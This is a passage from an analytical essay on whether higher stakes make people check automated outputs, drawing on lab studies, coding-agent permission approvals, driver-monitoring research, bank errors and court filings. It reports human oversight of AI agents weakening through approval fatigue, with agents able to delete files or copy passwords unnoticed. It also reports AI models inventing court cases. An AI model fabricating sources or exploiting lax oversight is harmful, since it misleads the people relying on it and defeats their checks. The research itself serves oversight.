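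These reports are therefore consistent, but they don't show that holding pilots accountable makes them more careful. Conscientious pilots probably tend both to feel accountable and to check. Some pilots may also have remembered checking a lot and so said that they felt accountable. Only the experiment from 2000 reports that assigned accountability reduced errors, and its participants were students.

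*Check the box!* suggests that people can feel more responsible without checking more. To find out whether the reminder had worked, the experimenters asked participants how far they agreed that they had checked the dashboard's assessment because they felt responsible under data protection law. Those who had read the reminder agreed more strongly than those with basic instructions (3.5 against 2.6 out of 5). However, the computer's records of what they opened show no significant increase in checking, so an employer who relied on the questionnaire alone would have thought that the reminder had worked.

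The experimenters suggest two reasons for its failure. People in an experiment generally expect somebody to evaluate them, so even the group with basic instructions may have felt responsible. Earlier research also suggests that people make better decisions when they are responsible for how they decide, but not when they are responsible only for the outcome.

But accountability for the process doesn't reliably help either. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments in which people made a series of judgements and had to justify a random selection of them. Having to justify a judgement made people less confident in it but no more accurate. The judgements did not involve automation, but the results are a reason to doubt that asking reviewers for an explanation will by itself make them better at spotting errors.

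### Sharing the job with somebody else

A second reviewer is a common safeguard for expensive decisions, and Skitka's experiment on training also tested how much a partner helps. 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One student in each pair acted as the pilot, and the other helped watch the map and gauges while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

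Students missed 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce, and having a partner made no significant difference. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Pairs also didn't follow significantly fewer of the aid's wrong instructions than students working alone. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which two-person crews of professional pilots also made these errors, but that study didn't test pilots working alone for comparison.

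The co-pilots may have been too busy with their sums to help, in which case the result would be weak evidence about partners who have nothing else to do. The members of each pair may also have relied on each other. Or both may have relied on the aid, in which case they would tend to make the same mistakes and a second person would add little protection.

There is some evidence that people hand responsibility to the machine. In Skitka's first experiment, students rated how far the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the tasks. Those who gave higher ratings tended to have followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66, the strongest Skitka reports. However, students made these ratings afterwards, and those who had followed the aid closely might have described it this way because they had done so.

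Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt and Linda Onnasch studied this more directly in 2023. They had 42 people search pictures of circuit boards for defects, half of them working alone and half checking boards that a robot had already inspected. Near the end, the robot missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3. The two groups spent about the same time searching and covered about the same area of each picture. As with Manzey's students, the difference seems to be in how attentively people looked, which you could not tell from a record of their checking.

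### Harder checks

The checking rule predicts that people will check less when checking takes more effort. Manzey and colleagues could test this because some faults in their simulation were harder to confirm than others. Students opened 97.6% of the readings they needed when confirming a diagnosis took two readings, and 93.1% when it took three or four. The most complex faults also required students to adjust the system and watch what happened, and for these they completed 91.1% of the steps.

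The decline was small, but students were checking nearly everything to begin with. It was concentrated in the least convenient checks. Students whose aid carried out the whole repair once they approved it tended to skip the adjustments for complex faults, although they still opened most of the readings. They had become used to the aid doing this kind of work for them.

A machine's output can be made more detailed without becoming easier to check. In *Check the box!*, half the participants saw a single score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. People with the single score spent less time on the overview page (106 seconds versus 181 in the first task), but they did no less checking on the other pages, and their choices were just as good. Apart from a few keywords from the applicants' CVs, both versions of the overview showed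 only the dashboard's own ratings, and neither contained enough information to reveal the planted errors.

### Rarer errors

Most of these experiments included far more errors than a good system would make. Research on visual search suggests that this affects how many errors people miss. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, even though the tools were no harder to see and the consequences of missing one were the same.

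No machine gave advice in that experiment, so trust in automation can't explain the result. Wolfe and Michael Van Wert later found that rarity mostly changes people's readiness to report a target, rather than their ability to tell targets from other objects. After many pictures without a tool, people need stronger evidence to decide they have found one, and they stop searching sooner.

This could undermine a reviewer's work even where stakes are high, but common errors can also be hard to catch. In the last block, where every answer the AI gave was wrong, Schlicker and colleagues' participants still missed 42% of the errors. They had to find a heart murmur and overcome a confident recommendation, whereas Wolfe's participants only had to find a tool.

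### How these effects compare with the effect of stakes

The table lists some of these results alongside two experiments that raised the stakes. The tasks and starting points differ so much that only the rough size and direction of each change are meaningful.

| What changed | Errors caught before the change | Errors caught after it |
|---|---|---|
| The aid had already failed once (Manzey and colleagues) | 80% | 95% |
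| Students learned about over-reliance (Skitka) | 36% | 57% |
| Students learned that they must check (Skitka) | 36% | 45% (not significant) |
| A robot had inspected the boards first (Cymek and colleagues) | 84% | 66% |
| Targets became rare (Wolfe and colleagues) | 93% | 70% |
| People received pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 20% | 42% |
| People had a larger bonus and a stricter target (Johnson) | 42% | 33% (not significant) |

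Johnson's figures cover only cases where participants had first made the right diagnosis alone. On these numbers, one earlier failure or a lesson about over-reliance made students more careful without putting more money at risk. The improvement was about as large as the best result for stakes, which combined money with feedback.

A higher catch rate could also mean that people rejected more outputs in general. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers and fewer correct ones, so they got better at telling the two apart. Skitka does not report how often each training group ignored correct instructions, so it is possible that the lesson about over-reliance made students more suspicious of all instructions. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, students with an aid accepted almost every correct diagnosis, but there is no similar figure for those who had seen it fail.

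A fairer test varies the stakes and a rival factor in the same task. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five such studies, in which 731 people tried to find their way out of mazes with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers varied how hard the mazes were, how hard the AI's explanations were to follow, and, in one study, how much people could earn. All three affected how much people relied on the AI. People followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made a hard maze easier to check, and when they could earn a larger bonus.

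Those results support the stakes account, because money alone changed how often people accepted wrong advice. They also fit Holstein and colleagues' formula, which depends on the effort of working out an answer relative to the reward for being right. Halving the effort therefore has the same effect as doubling the reward. But a maze is a favourable case, since anyone who traces the path can be certain whether the advice is right.

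Larger rewards can also help people find rare objects. In 2009, Vidhya Navalpakkam, Christof Koch and Pietro Perona had people search cluttered scenes for a familiar object, and varied how often it appeared and how much people gained or lost by finding or missing it. People found a smaller share of the objects when they were rare, as in Wolfe's experiment, but larger rewards for finding them restored the detection rate. Their behaviour was close to what would have earned them the most money.

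Signal detection theory shows how this can happen without better checking. A reviewer who wants to keep total losses low should reject an output when the evidence is at least K times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one, where

K = (number of correct outputs ÷ number of wrong outputs) × (cost of rejecting a correct output ÷ cost of accepting a wrong one)

Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and both mistakes are equally bad. If half of the outputs are wrong, K is 1 and the reviewer catches 84% of the errors. If one output in 100 is wrong, K rises to 99 and the catch rate falls to about 10%. If accepting a wrong output then becomes 99 times as bad, K returns to 1 and the catch rate to 84%.

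The false rejection rate also returns to 16%. When half of the outputs were wrong, this meant few wrong rejections for each error caught. With 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, the reviewer would catch about 8 of them and wrongly reject about 157 correct outputs. The reviewer's d′ is 2 throughout, so high stakes have made up for the rarity of errors only by making the reviewer more willing to reject outputs.

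## People checking automated systems at work and on the road

Most participants in these experiments reviewed a machine's output for an hour or two and had little to lose beyond part of their pay. At work, people may review the same system for months, with other tasks waiting and real losses if they miss an error. Programmers who approve the actions of AI coding agents leave a record of every decision, and researchers have filmed drivers supervising cars that steer themselves. This evidence shows how much people check when an error could do real harm and how their checking changes with practice, but it can't isolate the effect of the stakes because nobody varied them in either setting.

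### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Many agents ask the programmer for permission before running a command. The stakes vary greatly between requests. Listing the files in a folder is harmless, but deleting a database could destroy a company's records.

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier company article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

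A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are safe. If 3% of the requests deserved rejection, a programmer who judged every one correctly would also approve 97%.

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more than single commands. That may be true, but users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different method or have thought of something to add. A command usually carries out work the user has already asked for, so it gives them less to disagree with. Even if people do scrutinise plans more, this doesn't clearly show that higher stakes make them more careful, because a plan does nothing by itself, while an approved command runs at once.

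Plans are also easier to judge because they are in ordinary language. Permission requests usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Of 290 reports about agents and users' files, the paper attributes 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 of those cases, people had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave too little information (some cases involved both). Higher stakes might lead someone to reread a command, but that won't show them what is in the script it runs.

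### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure checking more directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not that the test was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

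Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

This is a much better measure of checking than the approval rate, since every tester faced a command that deserved rejection. The sample was also large enough that chance alone could hardly have moved the overall figure by more than two or three percentage points. But the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, and investigating would have slowed them down. Programmers protecting their own work might well do better. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the test could also have overstated how much people check.

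The danger was visible only in the text of the command, and the study didn't vary how severe it was or what the testers stood to lose. The result therefore shows that people often miss or ignore a sign of high stakes, but not whether they would have checked more if they had stood to lose something.

The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, since the testers had seen dozens of harmless requests by then, and it also resembles the rarity effect. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been quick to approve things from the start. This is hard to rule out because Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when the command appeared.

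Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands, so we can't calculate their discrimination. Suppose, for example, that testers early in a session rejected 3% of safe commands and those late in a session rejected 0.5%. Then

early: d′ = z(0.17) − z(0.03) = −0.954 − (−1.881), or about 0.93

late: d′ = z(0.05) − z(0.005) = −1.645 − (−2.576), or about 0.93

With these invented false rejection rates, testers late in a session would be just as good at telling dangerous commands from safe ones as they were earlier, but readier to approve both. If the false rejection rate had stayed at 3%, d′ would have fallen to about 0.24, meaning that testers had almost stopped telling the two apart. These cases call for different remedies, because a greater fear of loss might make people less ready to approve commands but would help less if they were no longer reading them.

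Anthropic published these figures to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly. It still recommends that people review "high-stakes changes to production infrastructure" themselves, meaning changes to the systems that customers depend on. That advice may be sensible, but it assumes that people will review such changes better than the testers reviewed their one dangerous command, and the test provides no evidence that they will.

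### Giving permission in advance

Many Claude Code users avoid having to approve each command. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without approval. It also found that 62% had at some point switched off permission requests or told the agent to stop asking about a certain kind of command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

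Under a standing permission, the stakes of a particular command can't influence anyone. The user decides once, probably with routine commands in mind, and a later command can run under the same rule even if it would do far more harm.

People who give permission in advance can still supervise the system. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites records from millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have moved their attention from single requests to the progress of the work. That could be a better use of their time, but an interruption comes too late if the agent has already deleted something they can't restore.

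*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that compared other ways of giving permission. A researcher named Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved or rejected each action themselves, some left approval to another AI model, and some wrote rules in advance about which consequences to allow. The rules blocked fewer of the actions that went too far than either of the other methods, partly because people who could write a rule often chose "ask me" and then approved the action when asked. They seem to have overestimated how well they would judge at the time.

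### Watching the road for a month

Drivers who use partial automation have much more to lose than Anthropic's testers. These systems steer the car within its lane and control its speed, but they can't handle every hazard, so the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over. A driver who fails to do so could die or kill someone else. In the two fatal crashes covered by NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the people killed were driving other cars.

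The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab have studied everyday driving by lending volunteers a car for about a month and recording their behaviour. In IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), ten people drove a Volvo with a system called Pilot Assist. After a month, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the start. They were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

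IIHS published these corrected figures after it found mistakes in how the researchers had coded the video. The direction of the change is more informative than its size, because ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate and a large ratio can start from a very small number. If drivers took their hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time at first, for example, 17 times as much would still be under 9%.

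A larger study of Pilot Assist had less uniform results. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 29 drivers in three groups, who drove the Volvo before, between or after two software updates. The research paper, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, compares the drivers' first two weeks with their last two.

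All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. In the first two groups, these distractions became more common in the second half of the month. The third group changed little, because its members were already distracted more than 30% of the time in the first half.

The reason for the difference is unclear. The third group had newer software, but the researchers had also changed their recruiting to include only people who drove a lot on highways. Drivers in all the groups also chose when to use Pilot Assist. If they switched it on when traffic was light, or when they wanted to read a message, this could explain part of the difference from manual driving. Their choices could also explain some of the change over time, if they gradually learned where the system worked best.

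### Satisfying the reminder

A second study in the same IIHS article shows how people can respond to attention reminders without becoming more attentive. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. At that time, the car monitored the driver's attention only by sensing small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, it displayed a reminder. If the driver didn't respond, the alerts became louder and more insistent, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

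The volunteers drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. About half of these came when a driver had at least one hand on the wheel, so a warning didn't necessarily mean the driver was distracted. Drivers usually nudged the wheel within about three seconds of a warning. Only 72 warnings escalated, and in 16 of those cases the car disabled Autopilot, 12 times for the same driver.

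From the first week to the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. During the reminders, and in the ten seconds before and after them, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel, so the fall in escalations doesn't show that they were becoming more careful. They had learned when they would have to respond and how small a movement would be enough, which is similar to a programmer clicking "approve" without reading.

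The reminders changed drivers' behaviour quickly and reliably, and may have made the drivers safer, because shorter lapses are less dangerous than long ones. However, IIHS notes that lapses can become so frequent that the brief periods of attention between them do little good.

### Why danger doesn't keep drivers watching

Drivers still looked away even though they risked their own death, which is about as large a personal loss as any reviewer could face. The checking rule offers one explanation, because the expected loss can be small when a crash is very unlikely. Suppose that looking at a phone for two seconds adds a 1 in 100 million chance of a fatal crash, and that a driver counts their own death as a loss of $10 million. The expected cost of the glance is 10 cents, which many people would accept to read a message.

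Over a year, 5,000 such glances add up to an extra 1 in 20,000 chance that the driver dies. The expected cost is $500, not counting harm to other people on the road. But drivers decide about one glance at a time, and usually nothing bad happens.

Drivers may also feel no danger. Malay Mail (2024) printed a response to the IIHS studies which accepts that Pilot Assist can reduce visual attention and attributes this to drivers feeling safe when it is on. The feeling may be partly justified, since the car does brake and steer for them. But if drivers don't feel the danger, it can't make them check the system more carefully.

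Some evidence suggests that drivers respond to the risks they notice. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, cites 2018 research which suggests that people disengage from driving in situations that seem less risky. This fits the simulator study in which drivers watched less video in heavy rain. But a road can seem safest where the automation is weakest. An empty highway at night gives drivers little to worry about, yet the emergency braking in the Fords that NTSB investigated probably could not have handled a stationary car there.

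The NTSB also distinguishes drivers who deliberately do something else, such as texting or playing a game, from drivers whose minds wander because they have so little to do. A greater fear of crashing could plausibly discourage deliberate distraction. It is less likely to prevent mind-wandering, since people don't choose to start it and often don't notice it.

In each of its earlier investigations of crashes under partial automation, the NTSB concluded that over-reliance had led to the driver's inattention. Incident reports like these can't show how common inattention is. But in studies of everyday driving that the NTSB reviews, including work from 2021 and 2025, drivers did more activities unrelated to driving under partial automation, and in other studies they looked away from the road for longer.

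The design of the car also affects how drivers respond to danger. Some systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others keep steering as the driver makes small corrections. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of owners of both kinds. In situations that most people would find unnerving, owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely than the others to say they would keep driving without holding the wheel. Both groups considered frightening situations, so the stakes don't explain the difference. But these are survey answers rather than observed driving, and drivers may have chosen their cars partly because of how they like to drive.

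### Cameras that watch the driver

Newer cars use cameras to judge where the driver is looking, which is better evidence of checking than a hand on the wheel but can still be misleading. In the Ford system that the NTSB examined, a brief glance at the road restarted the countdown to a warning. Before one crash, three glances totaling one second out of five were enough to keep the system from treating the driver as inattentive. When NTSB investigators had a person hold a phone on top of the steering wheel and look at it, the camera classified this as looking through the windscreen.

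European standards are stricter. Euro NCAP, a car-testing programme, gives its top safety ratings only to systems that detect when a driver's glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within half a minute. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds to reset the count. The European Union has required some form of distraction warning in all new cars since July 2026.

The United States has no equivalent standard. Its road safety regulator presented early results of research on driver monitoring in November 2025. In March 2026, the NTSB recommended that the regulator require systems that add up short glances and recognise when a phone is in the driver's line of sight. Such systems would not depend on drivers remembering how much they have to lose. But they could still lead some drivers to look at the road for two seconds without thinking about what they see, as Manzey's students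 did with their instrument readings.

### What people say about checking AI

Surveys cover many more people and tasks than the studies of programmers and drivers, but they record what people say rather than what they do. In two surveys of Americans from May 2025, the results depended heavily on the question. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe in their own words whether they check an AI's results. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes, and 13% said they always do.

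Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, asked 1,000 regular users of AI how often they take each of seven specific steps, such as searching online or reviewing the AI's sources. Only 14 people (1.4%) said they always verify responses, and 39 said they never do. Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain a ninefold gap in the share who always check. It is easier to claim a general habit than to say you always take a particular step.

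When Warren and colleagues asked people why they double-check, 38.9% chose the importance or high stakes of the subject, and about as many (39.8%) wanted to test the AI. More people chose making sure information was accurate for their own use (58.5%) or before they shared it (52.2%). These reasons overlap, since someone who checks before sharing may be worried about embarrassment, which is also a kind of stake.

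Some of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they check when a task is important or when a mistake would reach a client. Others said they don't check because they never use AI for anything important. Both reasons fit the idea that people check more when the stakes are higher, but respondents also gave reasons that fit competing explanations. Some had stopped checking because the AI had usually been right, and others said checking would use up the time they had hoped to save. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, a habit that won't catch errors that look plausible, even serious ones.

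The subject of a question can change how much people trust an answer. Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people an AI's response about gardening, mathematics or medicine, and people were sceptical of the medical one whatever label or sources came with it. This could reflect the stakes, but people may also think that AI knows less about medicine or that only a doctor should answer such questions. The researchers asked for ratings of accuracy and trust, so we don't know whether the sceptics would have looked anything up.

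### What workers say

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people in 2025 about using generative AI for knowledge work, such as writing and analysis. Those who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. Some said they checked its output to keep up the quality of their work or to avoid harmful consequences, and some said they didn't have time to think critically.

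These answers suggest that both stakes and expected reliability matter, but they don't show what causes what. Confidence in the AI may lead people to think less about its output, and people who think less about it may find fewer mistakes and so stay confident. Easy tasks could produce the same pattern, because people have good reason to trust the AI with them and to spend little effort on them.

Some workers respond to high stakes by not using AI at all. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, describes workers who verified AI output especially when they were answerable to people outside the business. Some made the judgement themselves when the consequences were serious. If this is common, the effect of stakes is hard to see in studies of reviewers, because the most serious work is never given to AI. The finding also offers little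 guidance to organisations that have already automated a decision and expect a person to review it.

Programmers' reports about coding agents are the easiest to compare with actual behaviour. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. The table shows some of their answers beside the closest available measurements from Anthropic.

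| What software practitioners report | What logs and tests recorded |
|---|---|
| 76.6% check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully | 13.6% of testers blocked a clearly dangerous command |
| 47.7% read permission requests carefully | Users approved 97% of requests |
| 33.6% have become less careful over time | About 17% of testers blocked the command early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more requests |

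The table's two columns cover different people, so it can't show that anyone misreported their own behaviour. Salerno and colleagues recruited some of their volunteers through online groups about AI agents, and those volunteers may be unusually interested in permissions. Their respondents, unlike the testers, were also describing work that mattered to them.

The answers may be true, but they are little evidence of how many errors people catch, because "more carefully" only compares how the same person treats different requests. Someone who ignores most requests and glances at the risky ones can honestly say that they check the risky ones more carefully. People also have to notice that a request is risky before they can give it more attention. A third of the respondents said that they skim requests, and a fifth said that they approve by default.

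Important work can also come with less time for checking. In the survey, 70.1% said they oversee an agent more closely when a task is important or risky. But one interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything." The interviewee planned to generate the code, test it and deliver it. A deadline like this often means somebody is waiting for the result, so an error may do a lot of harm when there seems to be the least time to check for it.

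### Higher stakes and less review

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how they review an agent's code and how they approve its actions. Many agreed that higher stakes call for more careful checking. For example, 65% wanted agents to stop and consult them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and half said they require additional human review for high-risk changes.

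Of the 105 developers who said they carefully review most or all of an agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who check one kind of output carefully may therefore hardly check another kind from the same system. Approving actions without close review may be reasonable if developers expect to catch mistakes in the finished code, but reading the code won't reveal that the agent copied a password or deleted a file along the way.

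How often developers approved actions without close review depended somewhat on the type of action, roughly as the stakes account predicts. Only 21% often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, while 36% often let one use the internet or other connected tools without it. But contrary to the stakes account, the 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the rest for six of the seven types of action.

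This doesn't show that danger makes people careless. Developers on medical systems may spend much of the day on harmless commands, and may have separate test systems and later inspections to rely on. They may also use agents more, and so face more requests. Wu and colleagues did not report adjusting this comparison for such differences.

Among the developers Wu and colleagues studied, 70% of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Heavy use could otherwise have explained it, because heavy users may have both heard of more problems and grown tired of approving requests. Developers who were more worried about the risks were more likely to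 take some precautions, such as removing private details before giving an agent a task, but no more likely to use safeguards on the agent itself, such as limiting what it could access.

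## Incidents in which costly errors passed a human check

Regulators, courts and journalists sometimes reconstruct the moment when somebody approved a very expensive mistake, in enough detail to show what was on the screen and what people did about it. Surveys and logs rarely record this. Three of the best-documented errors happened at Citigroup, one of the largest American banks. All three began with a person entering something wrongly, so they aren't pure cases of a machine producing a wrong output, but each time people also accepted what the software showed them.

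### A $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the FCA, Britain's financial markets regulator, fined the bank. One unit was worth over $7,600, so the order came to about $444 billion.

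The trader checked the order's value in a field that multiplies the number of units by their price. But the price feed was down and the software had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader didn't check them.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, only 18 of them visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and these stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader dismissed the other warnings with one click. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator that oversees the safety of British banks, the only warning about the order's total value was at the bottom of the list, and it was a notice that the software couldn't calculate the figure. The trader then clicked "OK" on a confirmation box that displayed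 the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes later. By then, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares and an index of European share prices had briefly fallen by 4%. The bank lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The trader presumably risked their job, but the bank bore the financial loss.

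The trader believed that the $444 billion order was for $58 million, so this incident doesn't show that people fail to look closely even when they know the stakes are high. Only the confirmation box showed the order's true size plainly, and the trader either didn't read it or didn't take it in.

Experience had also given traders a reason to ignore the warnings. In November 2020, according to the PRA, a trader on the same desk closed a similar pop-up and sent out orders with the wrong price limits. The trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. That year, the bank's internal auditors found that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override such warnings.

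Two other teams were supposed to notice unusual orders. One was covering for colleagues on leave and received 284 alerts about large orders. Its staff saw European markets falling and evidently realised that something serious was happening. They phoned the bank's trading desks and searched the news for a cause, but did not at first connect the fall with Citigroup's own order. The other team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

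### A payment that three people approved

In August 2020, Citigroup meant to pay $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. But it also sent them the loan's principal, about $894 million, which wasn't due until 2023, according to East & Partners' *Citi Wins Errant Revlon Wire Transfer Appeal* (2022).

A 2021 ruling by Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, explains how this happened. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then redirect the principal to an internal "wash" account. Redirecting it required changing three settings, but the person who entered the payment changed only one. A second person checked the entry, and a senior manager then approved it, writing, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

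Unlike the London trader, these three people knew that a large sum was involved, because the setting they were checking was meant to keep the principal inside the bank. They checked it, but they all believed that this one setting was enough. A more anxious reviewer with the same belief would probably have rechecked the same setting. The bank's manual said that all three settings were necessary, but people seldom look up something they think they know. The third link failed here because the checking could not expose the error.

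The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank and a prompt to continue, but not the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the same warning would have appeared for a correct payment, so it didn't help the reviewers tell whether this one was correct.

The lenders also had a chance to notice the error. Some returned the money, but ten asset managers kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled that they could. He thought it would have been "borderline irrational" for them to suspect that such a sophisticated bank had mistakenly sent nearly a billion dollars. His reasoning resembles the stakes account because it assumes that a bank would check such a large payment carefully enough to avoid a mistake. A lender who assumes this has less reason to question a large payment than a small one.

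An appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022, holding that the circumstances should have prompted the lenders to ask questions. Citigroup settled with all ten lenders that December, according to Law360's *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*.

### The $81 trillion credit

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Four small payments to an account in Brazil had become stuck, so an employee entered them by hand on a rarely used backup screen, according to The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025). The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete. A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error. Ninety minutes after the credit, a third employee noticed that the bank's account balances were wrong. Citigroup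 reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank.

The sum was roughly thirty times Citigroup's total assets, so anyone who took in the number would have known it was wrong. The first two employees were probably expecting $280 and didn't read the field closely. There is no sign that the third had more to lose than they did. The third caught the error because they were looking at balances, which no longer made sense, rather than at the transaction itself.

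People discovered the other errors in a similar way.

| | What the bank intended | What happened | Who missed it | How somebody found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revlon payment, 2020 | $7.8 million in interest | It also sent about $894 million of principal | All three people who handled it | One of the three reviewed the previous day's transactions |
| London trade, 2022 | A $58 million sale | A $444 billion order, of which $1.4 billion went through | The trader and two monitoring teams | The trader looked at a separate risk system |
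| Account credit, 2024 | $280 | A credit of $81 trillion | Two employees | A third employee saw that balances were wrong |

The London trader had opened the risk system to check whether a junior colleague had booked a different trade correctly. The system should have shown a position of about $1.1 billion that would gain if share prices rose. Instead, it showed a growing position of $800 million that would gain if they fell. In another case, a Citigroup employee almost credited a customer with about $6 billion by pasting an account number into the field for a dollar amount. The bank detected that mistake on the next business day, according to FStech's *Citi narrowly avoids $6bn copy-paste error*.

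These cases suggest that checking separate records can reveal more than checking the same screen again. However, an error is also easier to see once it has distorted the accounts, and a few cases from one bank can't show how often later checks succeed. Citigroup also says other controls would have stopped the $81 trillion from leaving the bank. If the first two employees knew this, they had less reason to check carefully.

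### Court filings with invented citations

Unlike the bank employees, who were handling their employer's money, lawyers who use AI risk their own reputations. AI models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and quotations. A lawyer who cites one may face a fine, a disciplinary complaint and news coverage that names them. Looking a case up in a legal database takes a minute or two and nearly always reveals whether it exists. If personal stakes make people check carefully, lawyers should be likely to catch these invented cases.

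In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. The other trusted a colleague of many years and signed the brief without reading the cases. Neither checked the cases against an independent source before filing the brief.

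Similar cases kept appearing even after this one became famous. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026, the total was 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

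The rising total does not show that lawyers have become more careless. The number of new cases is roughly

filings written with AI × share in which the AI invents something × share of those that the author fails to correct × share of the remainder that a court notices and writes about

Only the third term measures checking. If the number of filings that used AI tripled while the number of cases doubled, the share that went wrong would fall by a third. Nobody knows how many filings use AI, but use is clearly growing. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of summer associates (mostly law students on placements at law firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

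A fall in the number of cases is also hard to interpret. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and Robert reports that Charlotin credits this largely to better AI models. Lawyers may also be checking more, as they would if high stakes made people more careful. Or courts may be missing subtler errors. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court's observation that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. These are harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist.

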